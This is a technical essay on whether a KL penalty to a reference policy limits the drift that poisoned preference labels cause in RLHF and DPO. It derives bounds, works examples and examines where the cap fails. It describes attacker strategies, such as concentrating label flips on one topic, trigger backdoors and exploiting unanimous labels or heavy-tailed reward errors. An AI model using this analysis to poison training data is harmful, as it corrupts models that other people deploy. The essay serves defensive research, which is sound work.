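# KL regularization to a reference policy as a limit on poisoning-induced drift

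## Preference training, poisoned labels and the reference policy

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using people's comparisons of its responses. This stage follows pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons come from many people, often crowdworkers or ordinary users, and anyone who supplies false ones can change the model's behavior in ways its developers did not intend, which researchers call data poisoning.

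Most versions of preference training also penalize the model for moving away from a second model, the *reference policy* π_ref. A *policy* is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x, and developers measure the move by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. Because the penalty applies to any movement away from the reference, it may also limit the changes a poisoner wants, depending on how the training works.

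### From a label to a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers a Reddit post with two short summaries and asked them to pick the better one. Each choice gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. A *label flip* swaps the two responses without changing the prompt.

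A single choice carries no number that a training algorithm could maximize. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies one. It assumes that every response has a score, the reward r(x,y), and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

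If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. With a gap of 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the gaps, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that it doesn't change the best policy under the KL penalty either. An attacker therefore gains nothing by raising all the rewards for a prompt equally, and has to change the gaps between them instead.

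Developers then train a reward model to minimize −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the pairs. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs a single number. Training on a pair raises the reward of the preferred response, y_w, relative to that of the rejected response, y_l. If the pair's labels are flipped, training raises the relative reward of the worse response instead. Because the same network scores every prompt, a flipped pair also affects the rewards of similar responses.

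### The price of leaving the reference

In the last step the developers train the policy to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy itself generates. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

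Suppose only two responses exist. The reference gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, and training brings both to 50%. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Measured from the reference to the trained policy, the same change is 0.37 nats. RLHF uses the opposite direction, in which the penalty is largest for responses that the policy gives often and the reference almost never gives. If the reference had produced B one time in a thousand, the same move to 50% would have been 2.8 nats.

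The coefficient β converts nats into units of reward. If B scores one unit above A, moving B from 10% to 50% raises the expected reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1 the move costs 0.05 and is well worth making. At β = 1 it costs 0.51, more than it earns, and training would settle on a smaller one. (The objective has an exact optimum in closed form, from which the argument for a cap on poisoning starts.)

A real model has far too many possible responses to compute such a sum, so implementations sample text from the policy and average the log-ratios. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the policy receives the reward once, at the end of the response, and a penalty at each token. β alone does not determine how far the policy ends up from the reference. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019)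 found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they adjusted β during training to bring the policy to a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats for a task with continuations of about 24 tokens.

### What the penalty was for

The KL penalty was originally used for purposes other than security. In *Sequence Tutor*, an early example from sequence generation, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks to compose melodies and generate drug-like molecules. Because they did not fully trust their hand-designed rewards, they used the KL term to keep each network close to what it had learned from real data while the rewards corrected particular faults.

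Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL penalty when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with human labels. Labelers judged qualities such as whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, so the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent. When the team optimized an automatic sentiment score without the penalty, the model produced exclamation marks and strings of repeated adverbs.

Researchers added the KL penalty partly to keep text fluent and partly because a reward model learns from a limited range of responses, so its scores can be badly wrong on text unlike them. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. Rafailov and colleagues give much the same reasons, and none of these justifications mentions attackers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from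 Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations include a KL penalty as of 2026.

The case for staying near the reference policy depends on the reward model being accurate there and less accurate farther away. Poisoned labels can make the reward model wrong on ordinary responses close to the reference, where the KL penalty is small.

A coding error in the work of Ziegler and colleagues gives some idea of the result. It reversed the sign of the reward while still holding the model to natural language. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model, now rewarded for low ratings, learned to write only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not visibly limit the explicit content. However, the error reversed the entire reward, and a poisoner who corrupts a small share of the labels has much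 less influence over it.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the earlier reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference has log-ratios of zero, so its loss is ln 2, about 0.69, on every pair, regardless of which response is labeled as preferred. To express a reward gap of 1, the policy must shift the log-odds between the two responses by 1/β. At β = 0.5 that is 2 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about 7. At β = 0.1 it is 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference, as it does in RLHF.

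A flipped pair enters the DPO loss with y_w and y_l exchanged, and the policy learns from it directly. In RLHF, the false label must first change the reward model, and the changed reward must then change the policy.

### Rounds, and two kinds of reference

Developers often repeat the cycle of sampling responses, collecting labels on them and training the policy. Each pass is called a *round*. Stiennon and colleagues present their procedure as steps that can be repeated. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels continuously during training, but came to recommend separate batches because by the time the quality checks caught a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model. The same problem is relevant to poisoned labels.

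A second round forces a choice about the reference. With a *fixed reference*, developers penalize every round's policy for its distance from the same original model. With a *moving reference*, the policy that comes out of one round serves as the reference for the next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, treat the two as ends of a dial. In their model of repeated training, the reference for round t is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy: α = 0 gives a fixed reference, α = 1 a fully moving one, and values between mix the two. (They divide the KL term by β instead of multiplying, so a larger β in their formulas means a looser hold.)

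Developers use both fixed and moving reference policies. Stiennon and colleagues penalized departure from their original supervised model. Lambert describes the reference as static in most implementations but sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A moving reference is common in iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh pairs, and *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes it as the standard setting. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), each cycle starts from either the previous cycle's model or the initial one, and that starting model is the reference. Moving references predate RLHF for language models, as Jaques and colleagues cite a 2012 control method that penalized departure from the previous iteration's policy. The main reason to move the reference is that a fixed one eventually holds back improvement.

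If the reference can move, *drift* needs a stated starting point. In the earlier example with two responses, B had a probability of 10% in the original model and 50% after one round. If a second round raises B to 90%, the new policy is 0.37 nats from the previous round's policy and 1.76 nats from the original model. With a moving reference, the KL penalty applies only to the first distance.

### The attacker

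The attacker considered here controls a minority of the labels but not the training code, the choice of β or the original model. Rando and Tramèr (2023) describe this attacker as a malicious annotator in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The annotator contributes some prompts and labels the model's responses to them. During reinforcement learning, the reward model does all the scoring, so the annotator can influence the policy only through what the reward model learned from those labels.

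An attacker could plausibly get this kind of access. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies get preference data from crowdworkers or other firms' models and usually cannot trace where all of it came from. The benchmark poisons 3% of the pairs in one dataset and 5% in another. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single user without special access can change a model's behavior for everyone through prompts, upvotes and downvotes, if the developer trains on that feedback.

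Formal work makes different assumptions about how the attacker can change the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes label flips, which only reverse comparisons already in the dataset, from data injection, which adds new pairs. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) let the attacker flip any set of at most K labels. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study a much stronger attacker, who knows the whole training setup and can create whatever pairs the attack requires. They count the pairs needed to bring the learner close to a chosen target policy.

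An attacker may want a general change in behavior, one confined to a topic, or one tied to a *trigger*, a pattern in the prompt that switches the behavior on. Confined changes are harder to notice because the model passes ordinary tests. The attacks in *PoisonBench* use triggers. Some make the model mention a brand or a political subject, and others lower a quality such as truthfulness.

A KL penalty can protect against poisoning only if the reference policy is clean, because a penalty for moving away from a poisoned model would help to preserve the poison. In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr also put poisoned examples into the supervised stage that produced the starting model, though they report that the attack works without this.

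### Random noise and targeted flips

Preference data contains many wrong or disputed labels even without an attacker. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully, but the labelers still agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. With this much ordinary disagreement, a few percent of maliciously flipped labels would be hard to detect from disagreement alone.

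Experimenters often simulate honest error by swapping each pair with some probability p, as Fu and Xue do. These random flips do limited damage to any one comparison. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs the better response has a true reward advantage of 2, so labelers prefer it 88% of the time. Flipping 1,000 pairs at random lowers that share to about 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4, but the better response still leads on every topic.

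If an attacker instead uses the same 1,000 flips on a single topic that accounts for 1,000 of the pairs, the better response wins 12% of the time within that topic and the gap becomes −2. The error there is 4 units of reward, against 0.6 under random noise, and the other 9,000 pairs are untouched. These figures assume a reward model that treats the topic separately and fits it exactly. In a real model, the effect would be weaker inside the topic and some of it would spread outside. The example still explains why a method that tolerates 10% random noise may fail against far fewer chosen flips. Yang and colleagues note that most existing work on robust preference training addresses random noise or shifts in the data rather than an attacker who chooses the pairs.

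The first question is whether the KL penalty limits how far a minority of attacker-chosen labels can move the policy in one round, with a clean reference and a given β. The second is whether any such limit holds over many rounds, when each round's policy, including whatever the attacker has put into it, becomes the reference for the next.

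## Why a KL penalty should cap the effect of corrupted rewards

For any reward, reference policy and β, exactly one policy maximizes the penalized objective. It has a short formula in which the reward is always divided by β. Any error in the reward is therefore also divided by β, and the argument for a cap builds on this.

### The optimum in closed form

To find the best policy for a prompt x, take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by exp(r(x,y)/β), and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

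π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses. The exponent r(x,y)/β is the *tilt*, the amount that training adds to a response's log-probability before normalization by Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues give a short proof. In outline, solving the formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this expression for the reward turns the objective, for any policy π, into

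β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, because the KL divergence between two different distributions is positive. So π* is the only maximum, and every other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents, with a sequence of states in place of a single response.

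In the earlier example, the reference policy gave A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B scored one unit higher. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies B's odds by e, about 2.7, which raises B's probability to 23%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises B's probability to 99.96%.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, however rare it was in the reference. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows why this makes training fragile. If two responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can move the whole policy from one to the other, so an attacker could decide the outcome by adding 0.001 to the reward for one of them. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the same 0.001 changes the odds between the two responses by 1%.

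Xu also proves a stability theorem for an entropy bonus, a term that rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. For a single-step decision, the probability of any set of responses changes by at most the largest change in any reward divided by 2α, where α is the weight of the bonus. A KL penalty with coefficient β is equivalent to an entropy bonus of weight β on the reward r + β log π_ref, so the same bound holds with β in place of α. This bound is most informative about behaviors that are already common, but the concern with poisoning is usually about rare ones, for which a bound on probability ratios is more useful.

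### Three bounds on the change

Suppose honest labels would have produced a learned reward r, but poisoned labels produce r + δ. For a given prompt, the *corruption range* Δ is the largest value of δ over all responses minus the smallest. Only the range matters, because adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the optimal policy.

Putting r + δ into the formula gives a poisoned optimum, π_p. The reference and the honest reward contribute the same factors to π_p as to the clean optimum π*, so the two policies differ only by the extra tilt:

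π_p(y|x) = π*(y|x) exp(δ(x,y)/β) / N(x),

where N(x) is the average of exp(δ/β) over the clean policy's responses. This holds for any honest reward, so the developers do not need to know r to reason about the damage.

The first bound concerns individual responses. The logarithm of π_p/π* is δ/β − log N. Because N is an average of exp(δ/β), log N lies somewhere between the smallest and the largest value of δ/β. Both terms therefore lie in one interval of width Δ/β, and they cannot differ by more than its width:

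|log(π_p(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ Δ/β for every response y.

A behavior, such as recommending a particular brand, corresponds to a set of responses. Poisoning can multiply the odds of the behavior by at most exp(Δ/β). It reaches this limit only if it gives every response showing the behavior the highest reward error and every other response the lowest.

The second bound concerns the policy as a whole:

KL(π_p ‖ π*) ≤ Δ²/(8β²).

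A KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the first bound already limits it to Δ/β. For small corruptions the squared form is much tighter, because probabilities must add up to one, so increases for some responses force decreases for others. The derivation adds the poison gradually, as tδ with t running from 0 to 1. The divergence of the final policy from the starting one equals the integral of t times the variance of δ/β under the policy at stage t. Since δ/β stays within an interval of width Δ/β, its variance is at most (Δ/β)²/4. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so the divergence is at most ½ × (Δ/β)²/4, which is the squared bound.

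The same inequality is familiar in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the output of an algorithm. One standard algorithm there, the exponential mechanism, draws an output with probability proportional to the exponential of a score, just as π* does. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, study algorithms whose log-ratios fit within an interval of width η, which here is Δ/β. They credit the η²/8 bound to Cesar and Rogers (2021) and derive the exact worst case,

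η/(e^η − 1) + log((e^η − 1)/η) − 1.

At η = 2 the exact limit is 0.47 nats and the simple bound gives 0.5. At η = 10 they are 6.7 and 12.5, so the simple bound is close to the exact limit only when Δ is no more than a few times β. The analogy is incomplete because a privacy engineer first proves how much one record can change the score and then scales the score accordingly, but nobody has proved a value for Δ in ordinary preference training.

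The third bound limits the distance from the reference. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the optimum must earn enough extra reward to cover its own penalty, or the reference would beat it. The extra reward cannot exceed R, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards for the prompt, and therefore

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ R/β.

The same holds for the poisoned policy with the range of the poisoned reward, which is at most R + Δ. The bound covers any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, even if it isn't the exact optimum, and developers can apply it without knowing which labels are false. But it doesn't distinguish honest changes from malicious ones, and it is loose. With a reward range of 5 and β = 0.1, it permits 50 nats of divergence, five times what Ziegler and colleagues aimed for on short continuations.

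The KL penalty also gives a guarantee about performance. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximizing a KL-penalized reward is equivalent to maximizing reward against an opponent who can alter it within a limited set. In our notation (their β is the inverse of ours), the set contains every error δ for which the average of exp(δ/β) over the reference's responses is at most one. If the poisoning error is in this set, the policy's expected honest reward is at least its penalized score under the poisoned reward. The set allows large overestimates only on responses that the reference rarely gives.

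### A behavior that starts at 0.1%

Suppose the reference policy shows a behavior in one response out of a thousand, and honest training would leave that rate unchanged. Suppose also that poisoning adds an error with range Δ = 0.2 to the reward, and that β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use for DPO.

The greatest possible tilt is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the odds can rise by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4. They start at 1 to 999, or 0.001001, and reach at most 0.0074. The probability rises from 0.1% to at most 0.73%, so the behavior remains rare.

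The table repeats the calculation for β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues use for summarization, and for a much weaker penalty. The last column gives the divergence between the poisoned and clean policies if the behavior reaches its highest probability.

| β | Largest factor on the odds | Highest probability | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 0.008 |
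| 0.02 | 22,000 | 96% | 6.4 |

Because β appears inside an exponential, reducing it by the same factor can loosen the cap by very different amounts. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the limit by about half a percentage point, but cutting it again to 0.02 lets the behavior take over almost completely. The strength of the cap also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling β and every reward together leaves the optimum unchanged. Readers therefore can't tell how strong the cap is if a developer reports only β.

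The starting probability matters as much. With Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a behavior that begins at 27% can reach 73%, because the same factor of 7.4 multiplies much larger odds. This 46-point increase is close to the 50-point limit in Xu's theorem for errors between −0.1 and +0.1. The cap gives much less protection against an attacker who wants to shift an even-handed answer than against one who wants to introduce something the model almost never does.

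### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula for π* as an instance of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how well it accounts for the evidence, and then rescales. Here the hypotheses are the possible responses, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

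To make the evidence a true probability, they assume that rewards are never positive and treat exp(r) as the probability that a text meets some standard. In their example, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so at β = 1 the optimum is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training amounts to variational inference, which searches the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to this posterior.

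In Bayesian terms, the reference policy is the prior, and poisoned labels are false evidence that can shift the log-odds of a behavior by at most Δ/β. This limit doesn't depend on the prior, so false evidence strong enough to decide a close question may be too weak to make a very improbable behavior likely. Raising a behavior's probability from 0.1% to 50% takes a shift of 6.9 nats, which at β = 0.1 requires a corruption range of 0.69. Reaching 50% from one in a million takes 13.8 nats, or a range of 1.38. The low probabilities that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning gave to bad responses therefore make poisoning harder.

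The coefficient β determines how much weight training gives the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update. At β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds between two responses by the odds at which people prefer one to the other in the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by that factor ten times, whether the labels are honest or false, as if ten independent sources had reported the same preference.

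The Bayesian reading explains the form of the cap but doesn't tell developers which β to choose, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on such settings. It does distinguish two errors in training, which are aiming at the wrong posterior and approximating the right one badly. Poisoning causes the first error, and the bounds above assume that the second doesn't occur.

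### Five premises

The algebra is sound, so any weakness in the cap must come from what it assumes about real training. The argument uses five premises.

1. *The corruption has a useful bound.* Every reward error on a finite list of responses has some range, but a large Δ makes the bounds true and worthless. At β = 0.1, Δ must stay below about 0.3 to keep the odds within a factor of 20.

   In simple models, a limit on the number of flipped labels supplies a bound. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyzes DPO with a log-linear policy, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Each label flip shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, whatever the policy's current parameters. An attacker who wants a particular target policy must cancel the gradient that the clean data produce there, and if that gradient has length g, this takes at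 least g/(2β) flips. (A smaller β doesn't automatically raise the count, because g also depends on β.)

The paper gives a similar identity for reward models that are linear in fixed features. If the loss of such a model curves upward by at least m in every direction, and the feature vectors have length at most 1, then K flips can produce a range of at most Δ = 4K/m. Large neural networks have no such guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed reward errors, for which a useful Δ may not exist.

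2. *Training behaves like the exact optimum at the stated β.* This premise connects the formula to the model that developers actually obtain. The network may be unable to represent π*, and training may stop early or overshoot. The proof of the optimum shows how much precision the argument needs: a policy whose penalized score is ε below the maximum lies ε/β nats from π*. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.05 units of reward already leaves half a nat, as much as the second bound allows the poison in the worked example. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence, in which case the stopping point matters more than β.

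3. *A small divergence means a small change in the behavior that matters.* Developers can estimate the KL divergence during training, but they care about what the model does. This premise lets them treat a low reading as reassurance. It carries less weight if they rely on the first bound, which covers every response separately, but that bound requires a value for Δ, which nobody can read off a training run. In the worked example, the sevenfold rise corresponds to a divergence of 0.008 nats, and whether 0.73% is tolerable depends entirely on the behavior.

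4. *The reference is clean.* None of the three bounds counts harm that is already in the reference. This premise also supplies the low starting probability, which did most of the work in the example. If a poisoned reference showed the behavior 7% of the time, the same factor of 7.4 would allow 36%.

5. *The reference stays fixed.* The first four premises are enough for one round. The fifth extends the argument to later rounds, because none of one round's tilt then enters the next round's reference. With a moving reference, each round can add its tilt to those before it.

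## Where the cap fails within a single round

Three of the premises concern one round of training from a clean reference: the reward error has a useful bound, training ends near the exact optimum, and a small divergence means a small change in behavior. Each fails in settings developers commonly use, though often less severely in real runs than in theory.

### Unanimous labels in DPO

Dividing a reward error by β limits its effect only if the error is finite. In DPO, the reward is β times the policy's log-ratio to the reference policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward fitted this way can grow without limit.

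Suppose annotators compare responses A and B several times, and a share p of their labels favors A. Let h be the change in the log-odds of A over B, measured from the reference. The average DPO loss for the pair is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh),

and its slope with respect to h is β(σ(βh) − p). The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at

h = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

If 88% of the labels favor A and β is 0.1, h comes to about 20 nats. If every label favors A, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so the best policy never gives B. Raising β doesn't help, because the best h is infinite for any β.

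Small samples of labels are often unanimous. If people truly prefer A 80% of the time, three labels will all favor A about half the time. If a dataset has only one label for a pair, flipping it changes the optimum from never giving B to never giving A. With ten labels for A, one flip leaves nine against one, so h stays finite and still favors A. Triggers make the problem worse because honest annotators rarely write prompts that contain them, which leaves few honest labels to counter the poisoned ones.

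Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the result on a toy problem with three responses, ranked by one comparison for each pair. During 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on the top-ranked response at every penalty strength they tried.

The loss flattens as h grows, so training approaches the extreme slowly. If plain gradient descent acts directly on h, the reward gap βh eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps adds about 0.7 to it. But at β = 0.1, that increase adds about 7 nats to h, which multiplies the odds by about a thousand. Early stopping limits the damage, but the limit then comes from the stopping time rather than from β.

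Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps the target finite. In the notation used here, each labeled pair contributes

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h now runs from the rejected response to the preferred one. A unanimous pair pulls h toward 1/(2β) and no further. If a share p of the labels favors A, the best h is (2p − 1)/(2β), so flipping a share f of a pair's labels moves the log-odds by f/β. Flipping 5% of them at β = 0.1 moves the log-odds by half a nat, a factor of 1.6. But if the pair has only one label, flipping it moves the log-odds by 10 nats, a factor of 22,000. IPO therefore restores a cap, with Δ = f for the pair, and the cap is useful when honest labels outnumber false ones on the same comparison or when β is large.

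RLHF has some protection that DPO lacks. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice underfit unanimous preferences, so the fitted rewards stay moderate and the KL penalty remains effective. It is unclear how far to rely on this, because they describe explicit regularization of the reward model as an important part of early RLHF, whereas Lambert reports that most reward models have none beyond the standard loss. In that case, the underfitting depends on network size and training length, which developers choose for other reasons. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds that the two methods can have different optimal policies when an assumption implicit in the derivation of DPO fails, so a bound for one method need not hold for the other.

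### Extreme errors in a reward model

A separate reward model can still make very large errors on a few responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyzes the case where these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The normalizer Z(x) in the formula for π* is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. With a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum and the formula doesn't apply.

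A policy can exploit such errors with almost no KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference. A policy could choose responses with errors above 1,000 for 1% of its output and copy the reference otherwise. Its average reward would rise by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If it instead chose errors above one million for 0.001% of its output, the reward would rise by the same amount, but the divergence would be only 0.00015 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The paper proves this for every heavy-tailed distribution.

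For light-tailed rewards, however, the paper proves that a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the average reward. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), a policy that puts 1% of its output on errors above 1,000 gains about 10 units of reward, at a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats. Moving further into the tail doesn't reduce the divergence needed per unit of reward.

Any language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards always have a maximum. The paper is concerned with cases where that maximum is too high to matter. To see whether real reward models come close to this, the researchers tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and a normal distribution is light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with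 unusually high scores. Giving the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

This is good evidence that ordinary reward models don't have the problem, but nobody had poisoned these two. The paper's theorem that optimizing against a light-tailed reward still improves true quality also assumes that the error is independent of quality. A poisoner violates this assumption by introducing error on particular bad responses.

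A developer can remove the heavy tail by clipping each response's reward to a fixed interval. According to the paper, capping the average reward isn't enough, because a policy could still collect nearly all of it from a few extreme responses. Clipping restores a finite cap on drift, but the cap is often very high. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the odds of a behavior can still rise to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times their value under the reference policy. An interval 0.3 wide would lower that factor to about 20, but the same limit would apply to honest training.

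### A stiffer penalty

KL divergence only weakly penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses. If a response becomes 500 times as likely as it was in the reference, its log-ratio is only 6.2. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself, so the same response enters the average as 500.

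With both penalties, the ratio π/π_ref at the optimum is at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, where R is the range of the reward. With KL alone, it can reach roughly exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. The bound holds under poisoning if R is the range of the poisoned reward. However, it only limits how much the policy can raise a response's probability. The ratio can still fall as low as exp(−R/β), so an attacker could nearly eliminate a behavior that the reference shows occasionally, such as a warning.

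Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem in which the data contain no information about two rare responses, one good and one bad. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs, and gives a common response of middling quality a probability of one half. The learner mistakenly assigns the high reward to the bad response. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, DPO raises that response's probability from 0.05% to about 50%, while the chi-squared version keeps it to roughly 0.4%. Chance causes the mistake in this example, but a single false label comparing the two rare responses would cause it too.

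Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. They compared the two on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged how often each beat a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform equally well. DPO collapses when the penalty is weak, and longer training makes this worse. The labels were not poisoned, so the experiment shows that χPO resists ordinary reward errors but does not test it against errors chosen by an attacker. χPO's theoretical guarantee depends on the size of the reward error on responses the reference policy commonly gives, so it is strong against errors on rare responses but weak if poisoned labels have changed the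 rewards of common ones.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them by a worst-case rule that favors responses on which the policies agree. This should reduce the effect of false labels confined to one part of the data, but an attacker's labels would normally be scattered across all the parts.

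### Nominal and effective β

For Δ = 0.2, the odds can change by a factor of up to 7.4 when β = 0.1. When β = 0.0001, a value used in a PPO study of repeated training discussed later, the cap is e²⁰⁰⁰, which is too high to limit the change in practice.

No run comes close to a change of that size, because training stops long before the optimum. PPO also learns only from responses that the policy samples, so a high reward can't directly reinforce a response that never appears. A behavior with a probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples. DPO lacks this protection because its responses come from the dataset.

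A behavior's *effective* β, its reward advantage divided by the change in its log-odds, is one way to express where a run actually stopped. If a behavior with an advantage of 0.2 rises from 0.1% to 1%, its log-odds have risen by 2.3, so its effective β is about 0.09, even if the configured β is 0.0001. This value describes a finished run and may not hold for a longer one. It can also differ between behaviors, so a developer who measures it on helpfulness can't assume that it applies to a poisoned behavior that the network learns faster.

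The nominal KL coefficient may not reflect the penalty's actual strength, even before training starts. Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. Common versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is only 0.05, the division magnifies reward differences twentyfold, so a coefficient of 0.04 has roughly the effect that 0.002 would have with the original rewards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the usual loss penalizes each token separately and ignores the token's effect on the text that follows, so its gradient is not that of the intended KL objective.

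In 2025 and 2026, how developers use the KL penalty depends heavily on the kind of reward. Most RLHF keeps the penalty, but developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, often weaken or drop it. *DAPO* (2025) removes the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write code for graphics processors, tried a KL coefficient of 0.001, found that the reward stopped improving, and stabilized training by clipping gradients instead.

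In other experiments, the KL term makes little difference. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it changed a small model's average accuracy on mathematics from 53.4% to 54.0%, and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports no noticeable effect on training. *Self-Aligned Reward* interprets this as a sign that the model stays near its base without the term. If so, the KL term wasn't what kept the model there, and a developer shouldn't count on it to limit drift under a poisoned reward.

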